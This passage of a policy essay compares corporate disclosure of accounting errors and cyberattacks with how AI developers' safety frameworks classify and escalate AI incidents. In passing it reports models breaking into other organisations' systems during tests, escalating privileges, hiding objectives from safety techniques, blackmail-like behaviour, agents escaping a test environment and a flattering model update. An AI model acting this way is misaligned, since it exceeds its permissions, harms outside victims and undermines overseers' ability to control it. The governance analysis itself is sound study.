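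Management's conclusion then goes to the audit committee, a group of directors who are not executives. In a listed company, the committee hires and oversees the auditor, and it can reject that conclusion. But it rarely has its own staff to redo the analysis, so it relies on what management and the auditor tell it.

The SEC usually reviews a company's materiality decision much later, if at all. Its staff can question the company's reports by letter, and the agency can bring an enforcement case. Shareholders can also sue, and a judge or jury may then decide materiality years after the event. By then the outcome is known, and a risk that materialised can look more obvious than it was. Courts try to correct for this by asking what the company knew at the time.

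One big advantage of this chain over the current arrangements for AI incidents is that someone outside management sees the analysis before it becomes final, even when management has concluded that the error is immaterial. But the auditor's main job is to check the financial statements. If a company decides that a cyberattack or an AI incident is immaterial, no auditor has to investigate it and judge its severity independently.

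### Quiet corrections and open ones

A company that finds a material error in its past accounts must reissue them and warn investors not to rely on the originals. Accountants call this a "Big R" restatement. If the error was immaterial to the past accounts but correcting it all at once would distort the current year's accounts, the company can revise the old figures the next time it publishes them, with no separate warning. This is a "little r" restatement, or revision. The smallest errors need only an adjustment in the current period.

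An open restatement can bring lawsuits, a lower share price and demands that executives return bonuses, so executives have a reason to avoid one. Researchers can check whether companies correct errors quietly when they shouldn't.

*Materiality Decisions and the Correction of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2009) examines how companies corrected similar errors in lease accounting. In February 2005 the SEC's chief accountant clarified the lease accounting rules, and many companies with a lot of leased premises, such as retailers and restaurants, found that they had misapplied them. Some restated their past accounts, while others treated the error as immaterial and corrected it in the current period. Larger errors were more likely to lead to restatement, as one would expect if companies were trying to apply the materiality rules.

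That setting was unusually favourable to honest decisions. Many companies admitted the error at the same time, so restating carried less stigma, and the SEC had just drawn attention to the problem. A company might decide differently about an error that only it had made.

Later research has focused on errors that companies called immaterial. In *Immaterial Error Corrections and Financial Reporting Reliability* (2021), Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper treated corrections of these errors as possible evidence about how reliable a company's reporting is. In *Reporting Misstatements as Revisions* (2023), Thompson found that some errors that companies had quietly revised met at least one criterion for materiality.

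One would expect this if managers used their discretion to avoid open restatements, but it isn't proof that they did. The SEC staff's bulletin lists considerations to weigh, and an error can meet one of them and still be immaterial overall. Researchers also see the published figures but not the company's memo explaining its reasoning. Where an auditor and an audit committee agreed with management, the company may have had good reasons that don't appear in the data.

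Evidence about executives' pay is similarly hard to interpret. If companies with rules for recovering bonuses made more quiet revisions, executives may have been protecting their bonuses. It could also mean these companies had better financial controls and found errors while they were still small.

In a March 2022 statement, the SEC's acting chief accountant, Paul Munter, said that some materiality analyses appeared biased towards finding that an error was not material. He reported that revisions had risen from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020. Better controls might explain much of this, since the total number of restatements had fallen every year since 2013. But Munter's staff had read arguments from companies that they found unpersuasive, and he told companies to set aside their interest in avoiding lawsuits, reputational damage and the loss of executives' bonuses.

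Munter's statement is good evidence that biased analyses exist, because his office reviewed real ones. It shows little about how common they are, because the SEC's staff don't review a random sample and companies are more likely to consult them about close cases.

In October 2022 the SEC adopted a rule under which listed companies must recover excess bonuses from executives after either kind of restatement, whether or not anyone was at fault. Executives can therefore no longer keep excess bonuses by calling a restatement a revision, but they may still keep them by correcting the error entirely in the current period, which doesn't trigger the rule. An AI company could similarly make some consequences, such as a pause in testing or an outside review, depend on observable facts about an incident rather than on whether staff label it serious.

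### Cyberattacks that companies kept to themselves

Cyberattacks are more like AI incidents than accounting errors are. The company often learns of the attack long before anyone else, the facts emerge slowly, and if the company discloses nothing, outsiders can't tell whether an attack occurred.

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that companies disclosed themselves with attacks that outsiders revealed. They found that share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month when a company disclosed an attack and by about 3.6% when an outsider revealed one, and concluded that companies disclose the milder attacks and withhold the more severe ones. They also used the two price reactions to estimate that managers disclose an attack only when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has occurred.

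This closely matches Dye's theory of why companies can keep bad news quiet, but part of the five-fold difference may have other causes. Investors may punish a company for concealing or failing to notice an attack, as well as for the damage it did. Outsiders are also more likely to discover large attacks than small ones, so the sample probably leaves out many minor attacks that companies kept quiet. Some companies may have had nothing to withhold, because they first heard of the attack from the outsider.

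Any concealment may have been lawful. At the time, the SEC had issued guidance on disclosing cyberattacks but had no rule setting a deadline.

### A deadline that the company starts

In July 2023, the SEC adopted a rule requiring companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days. They disclose it under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form US companies use to report important events between their regular reports. The four days begin when the company determines that the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident.

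Suppose a company discovers an intrusion on 1 March, decides on Monday 22 March that it is material, and files its report on Friday 26 March. It has met the four-day deadline, although investors learned of the intrusion 25 days after the company did. If it decides the intrusion is immaterial, the deadline never applies. The SEC tried to limit delays by requiring companies to make the determination "without unreasonable delay", but a company investigating in good faith may need weeks, and from outside it looks much like one that is stalling.

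The deadline doesn't run from discovery because a company often doesn't know on the first day of an intrusion what the attackers took, and many reports would be worthless. Early publication can also help the attackers. The rule lets a company delay disclosure if the US attorney general finds that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

The rule also produced false alarms, at least in its first months, when some companies reported more than they had to, perhaps because they feared being the first found in violation. In January 2024 Microsoft used Item 1.05 to report that state-sponsored hackers had read some employees' email, but said the incident had not had a material impact on its operations. In May 2024 the SEC official in charge of corporate filings asked companies to use a different part of the form for incidents they had not found to be material, so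 that investors could tell which ones mattered.

In May 2025, five banking associations petitioned the SEC to withdraw the Item 1.05 rule, arguing among other things that early disclosure interferes with the response to an attack.

The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident also fits AI incidents poorly. It covers an unauthorised occurrence on or through a company's information systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. The definition might apply if an AI agent damages its own developer's systems, but when Mythos 5 broke into another company's infrastructure, the main danger was to the victim. A listed victim might have had to consider filing a report, while the developer might not.

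### What happened to companies that played down a breach

On 22 October 2024 the SEC announced settlements with four technology companies over how they had described cyberattacks. All four had suffered intrusions linked to the compromise of SolarWinds software, which many businesses and government agencies used.

| Company | What the SEC found | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | It described the risk of attacks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions, in which attackers took gigabytes of data | $4 million |
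| Avaya | It disclosed access to a limited number of emails but not to at least 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
| Check Point | It described intrusions and the risks from them in generic terms | $995,000 |
| Mimecast | It did not disclose what kind of code the attackers took or how many encrypted credentials they accessed | $990,000 |

The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. In three of the cases, they had made disclosures that the SEC considered too limited or too vague, and Unisys had described an actual event as a possibility. Inadequate disclosure of this kind is probably a more common failure than complete silence. A company that words its reports carefully can believe it has been honest while still misleading investors.

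Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They accused the agency of judging the companies in hindsight and treating immaterial details as material, and they thought other companies would respond by filling their filings with such details. Their objection has some merit, because an investor who knows that a state-backed hacker got into Avaya's email may not care much about 145 files as well. But Avaya knew the number of files when investors didn't, and it was in a poor position to be the only judge of whether that number mattered.

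A federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds itself in July 2024, partly because some of the claims relied on hindsight, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. Whether a regulator corrects companies' classifications thus depends on who runs the regulator and what courts will accept, as well as on the facts. The four penalties also totaled only about $7 million, which a large company could easily consider cheaper than a 3.6% fall in its share price.

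### Risks that had already occurred

*In re Alphabet* (2021) explains when a warning about the future becomes misleading. In March 2018, Alphabet's subsidiary Google discovered that a software flaw in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. It fixed the flaw and found no evidence that anyone had misused the data. In AI incident terms, this was arguably a near miss.

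According to the shareholders who later sued, Google's legal and policy staff wrote a memo warning senior executives that disclosing the flaw would bring immediate attention from regulators. The company did not disclose it. Alphabet had already warned investors that privacy and security problems could damage its business, and it said in its next two quarterly reports that these risks had not materially changed. The flaw became public only when *The Wall Street Journal* reported it in October.

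The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals allowed the main claims about these reports to proceed. It held that a company can mislead investors by warning that a risk could occur when it already has. It also rejected the argument that fixing the flaw had made it immaterial. The court decided only whether the shareholders' allegations were strong enough for the case to continue, not whether Alphabet had misled anyone. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

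The alleged memo also gives a rare view of how a company classified a problem internally. Staff escalated the problem to executives, as they should have. The prospect of a strong reaction from regulators tended to show that the flaw was important to investors, but it became a reason not to tell them. Better detection or faster escalation would not have changed this outcome, because the executives had the facts and still had a reason to stay silent.

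### What Anthropic told investors in 2026

Anthropic, a frontier developer, faced the same problem of wording when it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 26 October, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document in which a US company describes itself to future shareholders. Three weeks later, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described a plan to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $61 billion at the middle of the range. Because buyers can sue over material omissions in such a document, the company had a strong reason to disclose risks.

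Anthropic's disclosure to investors devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

Some of these pages describe events that had already happened. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, collected further credentials, changed system settings and viewed an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

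That reassurance is incomplete, because a model can keep to its task and still be misaligned in the means it uses. An investor who reads that the models kept to their tasks might not realise that Anthropic had called the behaviour misaligned a month before the filing.

Elsewhere, Anthropic mentioned past events alongside future possibilities. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's statement that safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The decision in *Alphabet* encourages wording like "have been", which tells investors that the risk has already occurred. Nolan and Mills report similar passages.

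| Subject | What Anthropic described as fact | What it described as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | People or models have got around them | They may get around them again, or the safeguards may fail |
| Dangerous weapons | Its most capable models have shown capabilities that could help people develop them | Misuse in biology could cause greater harm than past cyberattacks |
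| Oversight | Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives | Anthropic's ability to measure alignment may decline |
| Work inside the company | Models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research | Misaligned models could undermine that work or escape the intended controls |
| Resistance to control | AI models, including its own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail | AI systems could take harmful actions independently and at scale |

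This is fairly good disclosure by the standard of *Alphabet*. Anthropic said that its break-ins had happened, whereas Unisys had presented its intrusions as hypothetical. But most of Anthropic's statements of fact are general. "Have been circumvented" would be true after one minor failure or a hundred serious ones, so an investor can't use it to classify any particular incident.

Readers of the filing disagree about its candour. Mills calls it "unusually candid". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic downplays the danger considerably, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment problems mostly as ordinary ones. Both could be right, because Mills compares Anthropic with other companies selling shares, while Mowshowitz appears to compare its account with his own view of the danger. Marshall's fear of an avalanche is also relevant, because few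 investors will read 93 pages of risks, and the important sentences are hard to find among warnings about office staff and electricity.

In an amendment a week after its first S-1 filing, Anthropic also told investors that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatically accelerated AI progress in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes the amendment as an update of the financial results, not a response to SEC staff comments. If so, the company itself probably decided that investors needed to know the new estimate. The cover of the S-1 carries the usual notice that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy.

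The filing can't show whether securities law would have brought the break-ins to light, because Anthropic had already published the first three in July, when it had no publicly traded shares. A better test will be an incident that a listed developer discovers privately and would find embarrassing before an important product release. Legal risk is one reason to say less in such a case. Chakravorti points out that Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

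### Whether an investor's test can catch harm to outsiders

Harm to outsiders often reaches investors. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes treats rogue AI as an operational risk that grows as agents gain autonomy, and expects it to affect investors through legal liability and tighter regulation, among other ways. Ortutay reports that Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving *any* company's frontier AI could cause a public backlash that damages Anthropic's business. An investor in one developer may therefore want to know about another developer's incidents.

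In the *Matrixx* case, the people who lost their sense of smell were customers, not shareholders, but Zicam accounted for most of the company's sales, so a threat to the product also threatened the value of the shares. The investor's test covered the harm because the victims could identify the product and the company depended on it.

Securities law's materiality test works much less well for a catastrophe, because shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. Suppose an incident at a developer worth $1 trillion reveals a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $20 trillion. The expected harm to the world is $20 billion, but even if the catastrophe would wipe out the company, its shareholders' expected loss is $1 billion, or 0.1% of the company's value. That loss would reach 5% of the company's value only if the chance of catastrophe were 5%, which would put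 the expected harm to the world at $1 trillion.

Insurance doesn't close this gap. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Materiality also depends on the company's size. A $50 million loss from an incident is serious for a start-up worth $500 million and trivial for a company worth $1 trillion, even if the incident reveals the same dangerous capability in both cases. As frontier developers grow, larger and larger incidents will therefore be immaterial under the investor's test unless they also threaten the company's reputation or freedom to operate.

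This arithmetic may be too pessimistic for two reasons. First, bad news can move a share price by far more than the expected cost of the harm, because investors also anticipate how regulators and customers will react. Second, most large investors own shares in thousands of companies, so a catastrophe would hurt the rest of their portfolios. The second argument is economically sound, but the legal test normally concerns an investor deciding about one company's shares. The first is more useful in practice, although it makes materiality depend on public attention, so an alarming but harmless episode could easily be material when a technical result that points to a far greater danger is not.

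A lapse at Anthropic illustrates the difference. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. This safeguard failure was not necessarily an AI incident, but anyone judging catastrophic risk would want to know about it. Shareholders might lose nothing if nobody obtained dangerous help, and if somebody did, most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares in Anthropic.

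Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But under Delaware law, the right to sue to enforce that balance belongs only to shareholders with a large enough holding, and not to people harmed by Anthropic's models.

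Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harm its products do to everyone else. It would have to explain, for instance, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He has a stake in the idea because he created a register of 103 AI risks that he uses to find gaps in the prospectus. Many of his examples, such as workers losing their skills, are far from catastrophic. Still, the document would cover harm to the public, which the investor's test leaves out. But Anthropic would write it, so the bias that Munter found in materiality analyses could easily reappear, and no auditor would review the reasoning unless somebody required it.

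## Who decides under AI companies' safety frameworks

Under frontier developers' safety frameworks, decisions about new models go from technical staff to executives and directors, in a process that partly resembles the one for accounting errors. The frameworks are much less clear about who decides when an incident happens.

Most of each framework concerns capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. A developer can plan for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, because it knows when the next model is due, designs tests in advance and can run more of them if the results are unclear.

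An incident may involve a model that passed its tests months ago and reveal something those tests didn't measure. For example, a model gets a high score on a cybersecurity test for breaking into a computer. If the computer turns out to belong to a real company, as it did with Mythos 5, the incident may show an unexpected willingness to use a known skill on a real victim. Someone then has to decide whether the incident is catastrophic-relevant, because a threshold based only on skill doesn't cover that willingness.

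### OpenAI's chain from staff to board

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical needs them during development too.

Before OpenAI releases a model, staff run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from several parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research, which may include outside evaluations. It also assesses the safeguards, but it only makes recommendations on whether to release the model. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or their designee, is responsible for "making all final decisions, including accepting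 any residual risks".

Leadership has a lot of control over the group that advises it. It appoints the members, who serve one-year terms, and the chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. It can also act without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This clause sensibly prevents the group from holding up urgent safety measures by never finishing its review, but it also lets the chief executive approve a release without waiting for the group's advice.

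The last body in the process is the board's Safety and Security Committee, created in May 2024, which oversees major model releases, according to OpenAI (2025). Under the framework, the committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports. The board "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". This power is strong, but leadership doesn't have to wait for the committee before acting, so users could have a model for days before the board reversed the decision to release it.

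OpenAI's classification of Astra, its newest model family, was a planned threshold decision. The company first warned that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, then ran more evaluations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the model had reached that level, the first OpenAI model to do so. The decision obliged OpenAI to add stronger safeguards, so it is some evidence that a developer can reach an inconvenient answer about its own model. But a Critical rating also advertises the model's capabilities, which weakens this evidence.

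OpenAI was changing its framework at about the same time. In the April 2025 version, it said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It also promised to halt further development of any model with Critical cybersecurity capability until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, two weeks before it announced Astra's rating. The company therefore had to decide what a Critical model required when one of its own models was about to qualify.

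The chain also depends on the staff who prepare the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. The framework makes leadership responsible for providing the resources to carry it out but sets no minimum. A Safety Advisory Group with full formal authority could still make poor decisions if too few people were running the tests.

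### Anthropic's chain from experts to trustees

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on risk reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December.

Anthropic's experts draft the report and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The report and the staff's feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two "make the ultimate determination" about whether the risk assessment is adequate and about any resulting development or deployment plans. Anthropic doesn't specify in the policy who appoints the officer or what happens if the two disagree. If the chief executive can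 replace the officer, the officer's involvement may not make the decision much more independent.

After approving the report, they must promptly send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that is supposed to hold Anthropic to its mission. They must also send the internal feedback, which is useful because directors who receive only a finished report can't easily tell which of its conclusions the company's own experts doubted.

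The board and the trust normally learn of the decision after the executives have made it. However, both must approve the report when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little danger because other developers' models are already dangerous. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, treats this requirement as an additional commitment for special cases. It covers an argument that a developer under competitive pressure would find especially tempting. But it applies only if the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, and the policy doesn't assign anyone to judge whether it does.

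| | OpenAI: new model | Anthropic: ordinary risk report | Anthropic: report that relies on other developers' risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, with feedback from other staff | Internal experts, with feedback from other staff |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust must also approve |
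| Who can overrule | Board | Nobody has a specific power in the policy, though the board keeps its general authority | Board or trust, by refusing approval |
| Who must be told | Board committee has "visibility"; the public gets results for major releases | Board and trust, promptly; at least 200 employees get the full report; the public gets a redacted one | The same people |
| Does an outsider have a say? | Outside experts advise if OpenAI asks them | The trust can require an outside review, but the reviewer has no veto | The trust has a veto; an outside reviewer does not |

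The table shows who has authority but not how they use it. If OpenAI's leadership had accepted every recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, that could mean that leadership respects the group, or that the group recommends only what it expects leadership to accept. An outsider would need the rejected drafts and the minutes to tell which.

Both companies also decide what their thresholds mean. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing overall progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady trend might continue. This argument is reasonable, but about four months later Anthropic told investors that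 it might imminently meet its definition of dramatic acceleration, so small changes in the wording could have large consequences. The chief executive and the officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

In the frameworks they published in 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI also kept the main decisions inside the company and gave outside experts at most an advisory role. Google DeepMind had internal governance bodies approve its response when a model approached a dangerous capability. At Meta, senior decision-makers reviewed assessments by internal and outside researchers. Microsoft gave the final decision to the executive officers in charge of AI governance or their delegates, who acted on a written recommendation. xAI planned to make a particular person responsible for each main area of risk.

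### Who classifies an unexpected incident

The Preparedness Framework has a fast track that could apply to an incident. If "a risk of severe harm rapidly develops", for example because the company's understanding of a model's safety has changed, the Safety Advisory Group can process a report urgently while its chair coordinates with leadership. Someone has to recognise the risk and request the fast track, but OpenAI does not assign that job to anyone in particular. An engineer who wrongly thinks an incident is routine will not request it.

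OpenAI comes closer to assigning responsibility for classifying incidents in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). The framework, published on 28 May, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan with procedures for deciding whether an event is an AI safety incident and for "determining severity and notifying appropriate internal teams". The company also analyses whether the law requires it to report the incident. However, the framework doesn't identify the person or team that sets the severity, or anyone who must review a decision that an event was not serious. In September, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported that OpenAI was introducing a process for raising safety issues internally.

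OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The threshold is much lower in its Frontier Governance Framework, where the risks include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. An incident that suggested a model could help someone kill 200 people would meet the second threshold but not the first. Staff could therefore disagree about whether an incident is catastrophic-relevant because they are using different documents.

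The two frameworks also treat loss of control differently. The Frontier Governance Framework defines it to include "evading the controls of a model developer or user", which fits the Hugging Face break-in well, since the agents had got out of their test environment. In the Preparedness Framework, undermining safeguards and acting autonomously for long periods are only research categories, for which OpenAI has not set High and Critical thresholds. However, if a model has a High capability in an area such as cybersecurity, OpenAI must also show that it has adequate safeguards against misalignment, and it gives "trying to escape a container" as an example of evidence that a model doesn't reliably follow instructions. An escape is therefore evidence in a review of safeguards, but nobody has to classify the escape itself.

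Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't assign anyone to classify incidents. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have clear authority over risk reports, but no stated duty under the policy to decide whether an incident is catastrophic-relevant. Someone at the company may still have that job, since Anthropic handles SB 53's definitions and requirements in separate compliance frameworks, and the people who investigated its incidents in July must have had some authority to do so.

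In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI has since published its Frontier Governance Framework, and a company can have rules that it doesn't publish. OpenAI told the institute that it already had protocols for AI safety incidents, with thresholds for escalation and staff on call. It also said it had withdrawn an update to its model GPT-4o because the update made the model too flattering, which suggests that staff can act quickly on at least some kinds of problem.

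Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave the clearest answer. It told the institute that it had a documented emergency plan for AI safety incidents, with a threshold for activating it, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster. It also said it had run at least one full live drill in the previous year. These are the company's own answers to a questionnaire, so they are weak evidence that the plan works. But the American frameworks lack a named commander, and adding one would take little effort. OpenAI, by contrast, gave drills a lower priority in its April 2025 framework, in favour of continuous testing of its safeguards by people trying to break them.

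Some companies have made promises about notifying governments, but these too have mostly concerned capabilities. The Future of Life Institute quotes Google DeepMind's statement that it aims to share information with the authorities if it assesses that a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The company would make that assessment itself, and it does not firmly commit to sharing the information. Anthropic's policy in 2025 committed it to notifying the US government if a model needed more than a basic level of protection. Version 3.4 of the policy contains no such commitment, though Anthropic's compliance frameworks may include similar duties.

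xAI went somewhat further in 2025. It listed emergency steps it might take if it learned of an imminent threat of a seriously harmful event, including calling law enforcement and temporarily shutting a system down. These steps would help with an obvious emergency, but many catastrophic-relevant incidents are near misses, in which nothing terrible is about to happen and the question is what the model might do next year.

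### When an incident forces a new risk assessment

A developer could commit to reassessing a model whenever certain events occur, which would let it respond well to an incident without having to label it catastrophic-relevant. The frameworks contain four commitments that an incident could trigger.

| Framework | Event | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Reasonable evidence that safeguards aren't working as expected | OpenAI checks the information and reviews the safeguards |
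| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for models under the EU AI Act | Reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as a serious incident, has materially undermined the case for accepting a model's risks | OpenAI completes a risk assessment and updates its report on the model as appropriate |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any it has publicly analysed | Anthropic publishes an analysis within 30 days |
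| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic substantiates a report that someone broke the policy, and the breach involves a material safety risk | Anthropic promptly notifies the board |

Only the second of these mentions serious incidents, and it applies only to models covered by EU law. Even for those models, an incident leads to a new assessment only if OpenAI concludes that it was serious and that it undermined the case for accepting the model's risks.

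Like the SEC's four-day deadline for cyberattacks, Anthropic's 30-day deadline starts from the company's own determination. It covers only models used internally. If a model already on sale attacks a real company during a test, the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish anything about the model until its next regular risk report, which could be six months away. Anthropic disclosed its July incidents within about a week of finding them, though the policy would have allowed it to wait.

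The fourth commitment has an unusually good safeguard against missed alarms. Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports, "whether substantiated or not", so the directors hear about complaints that the company dismissed. But the procedure covers the company's breaches of the policy, and a model can do something alarming without anyone breaching it. If Anthropic gave its board the same quarterly updates on AI incidents, including those staff had classified as routine, the directors could at least ask about the ones that looked odd.

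OpenAI may soon adopt a stronger rule. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The paper's guidelines for this documentation include investigating misalignment incidents. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices. Depending on how it writes the framework, an unexplained incident could hold up training, which would give staff a strong reason to investigate quickly, but also a reason to avoid classifying it as a misalignment incident.

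### What boards can see and stop

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can demand any report, but it can only ask about a particular incident if it knows the incident happened. Anthropic's directors automatically receive risk reports, internal criticism of those reports, and updates on alleged breaches. Neither framework requires the company to give directors the original records of an incident or a list of incidents that staff dismissed.

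Neither framework sets a schedule for board meetings. The most frequent regular update either requires is Anthropic's, which is quarterly. Quarterly updates are far too slow for a first classification, but a board could usefully check the classifications others made during the quarter.

Suppose staff dismissed 400 incidents in a quarter and were wrong about eight of them. If the board had experts examine a random 50, there would be about a 66% chance that the sample included at least one of the eight. Over four such quarters, that chance would rise to almost 99%. The experts would also have to recognise the mistake, which is harder than drawing the sample, but this would still be a way to find out, with little work, whether staff were regularly wrongly dismissing incidents.

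The boards' independence depends on who appoints them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. For EU purposes, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee these risks. Kahn (2026) writes in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust controls Anthropic's board and that the planned share sale will probably put increasing pressure on this arrangement.

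The trustees are probably the most independent people with formal authority at either company. When the trust appointed the economist Ben Bernanke in July, Anthropic (2026) said that trustees hold no equity and are independent of the company's management and investors. The trust also appoints its own members. So the trustees don't personally gain if an incident turns out to be routine. They might still be somewhat sympathetic to Anthropic because they are part of its governance, just as advisers on a flat fee leaned towards their own side in the experiments.

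Expertise is a bigger problem. A former central banker and an astrophysicist can tell whether an argument is sloppy, but few people outside the field could read an agent's logs and judge whether the agent believed its targets were real. Since April 2026, the trust has had the power to request an outside review of all or part of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. This partly solves the problem, but the reviewers might never see an incident that Anthropic leaves out of its report.

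In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. He returned within days, after most of the company's employees threatened to leave. A law firm that reviewed the events concluded that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety or security, so it isn't a clear case of a board overruling management on safety.

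Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Toner was on one side of the dispute, so her account needs some caution. If she is right, directors who had the power to remove the chief executive didn't know enough to oversee an ordinary product launch. OpenAI has since created the Safety and Security Committee, which should make such ignorance less likely. The employees' reaction is harder to address with new rules. A board that expects most of the staff to quit may hesitate to dismiss the chief executive, especially over an incident that has not yet hurt anybody.

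The power to reverse a single release, for example, would be easier to use and harder for outsiders to notice. Executives may also drop a plan because they expect the board to object. The public record could therefore look the same whether a board was very effective or did nothing.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

A framework also constrains a developer only if someone notices when the developer doesn't follow it. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose what goes into it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

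The complaint concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which sorts risks into four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI defines three risk tiers for each category except harmful manipulation, which has none. It describes its approach to that category as exploratory. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI committed to giving each new model a tier in each category. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them.

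OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It said that it publishes safety findings with its models and that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how it manages the most serious risks. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under that framework.

This is a fairly good answer for two of the four categories. The second and third tiers for cyber offence and for biological and chemical weapons closely match the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, so anyone who knows that OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity can place it in the third tier. OpenAI had no defined tiers to assign for harmful manipulation, and it had warned in the framework that testing models before release might not be the best way to deal with that risk.

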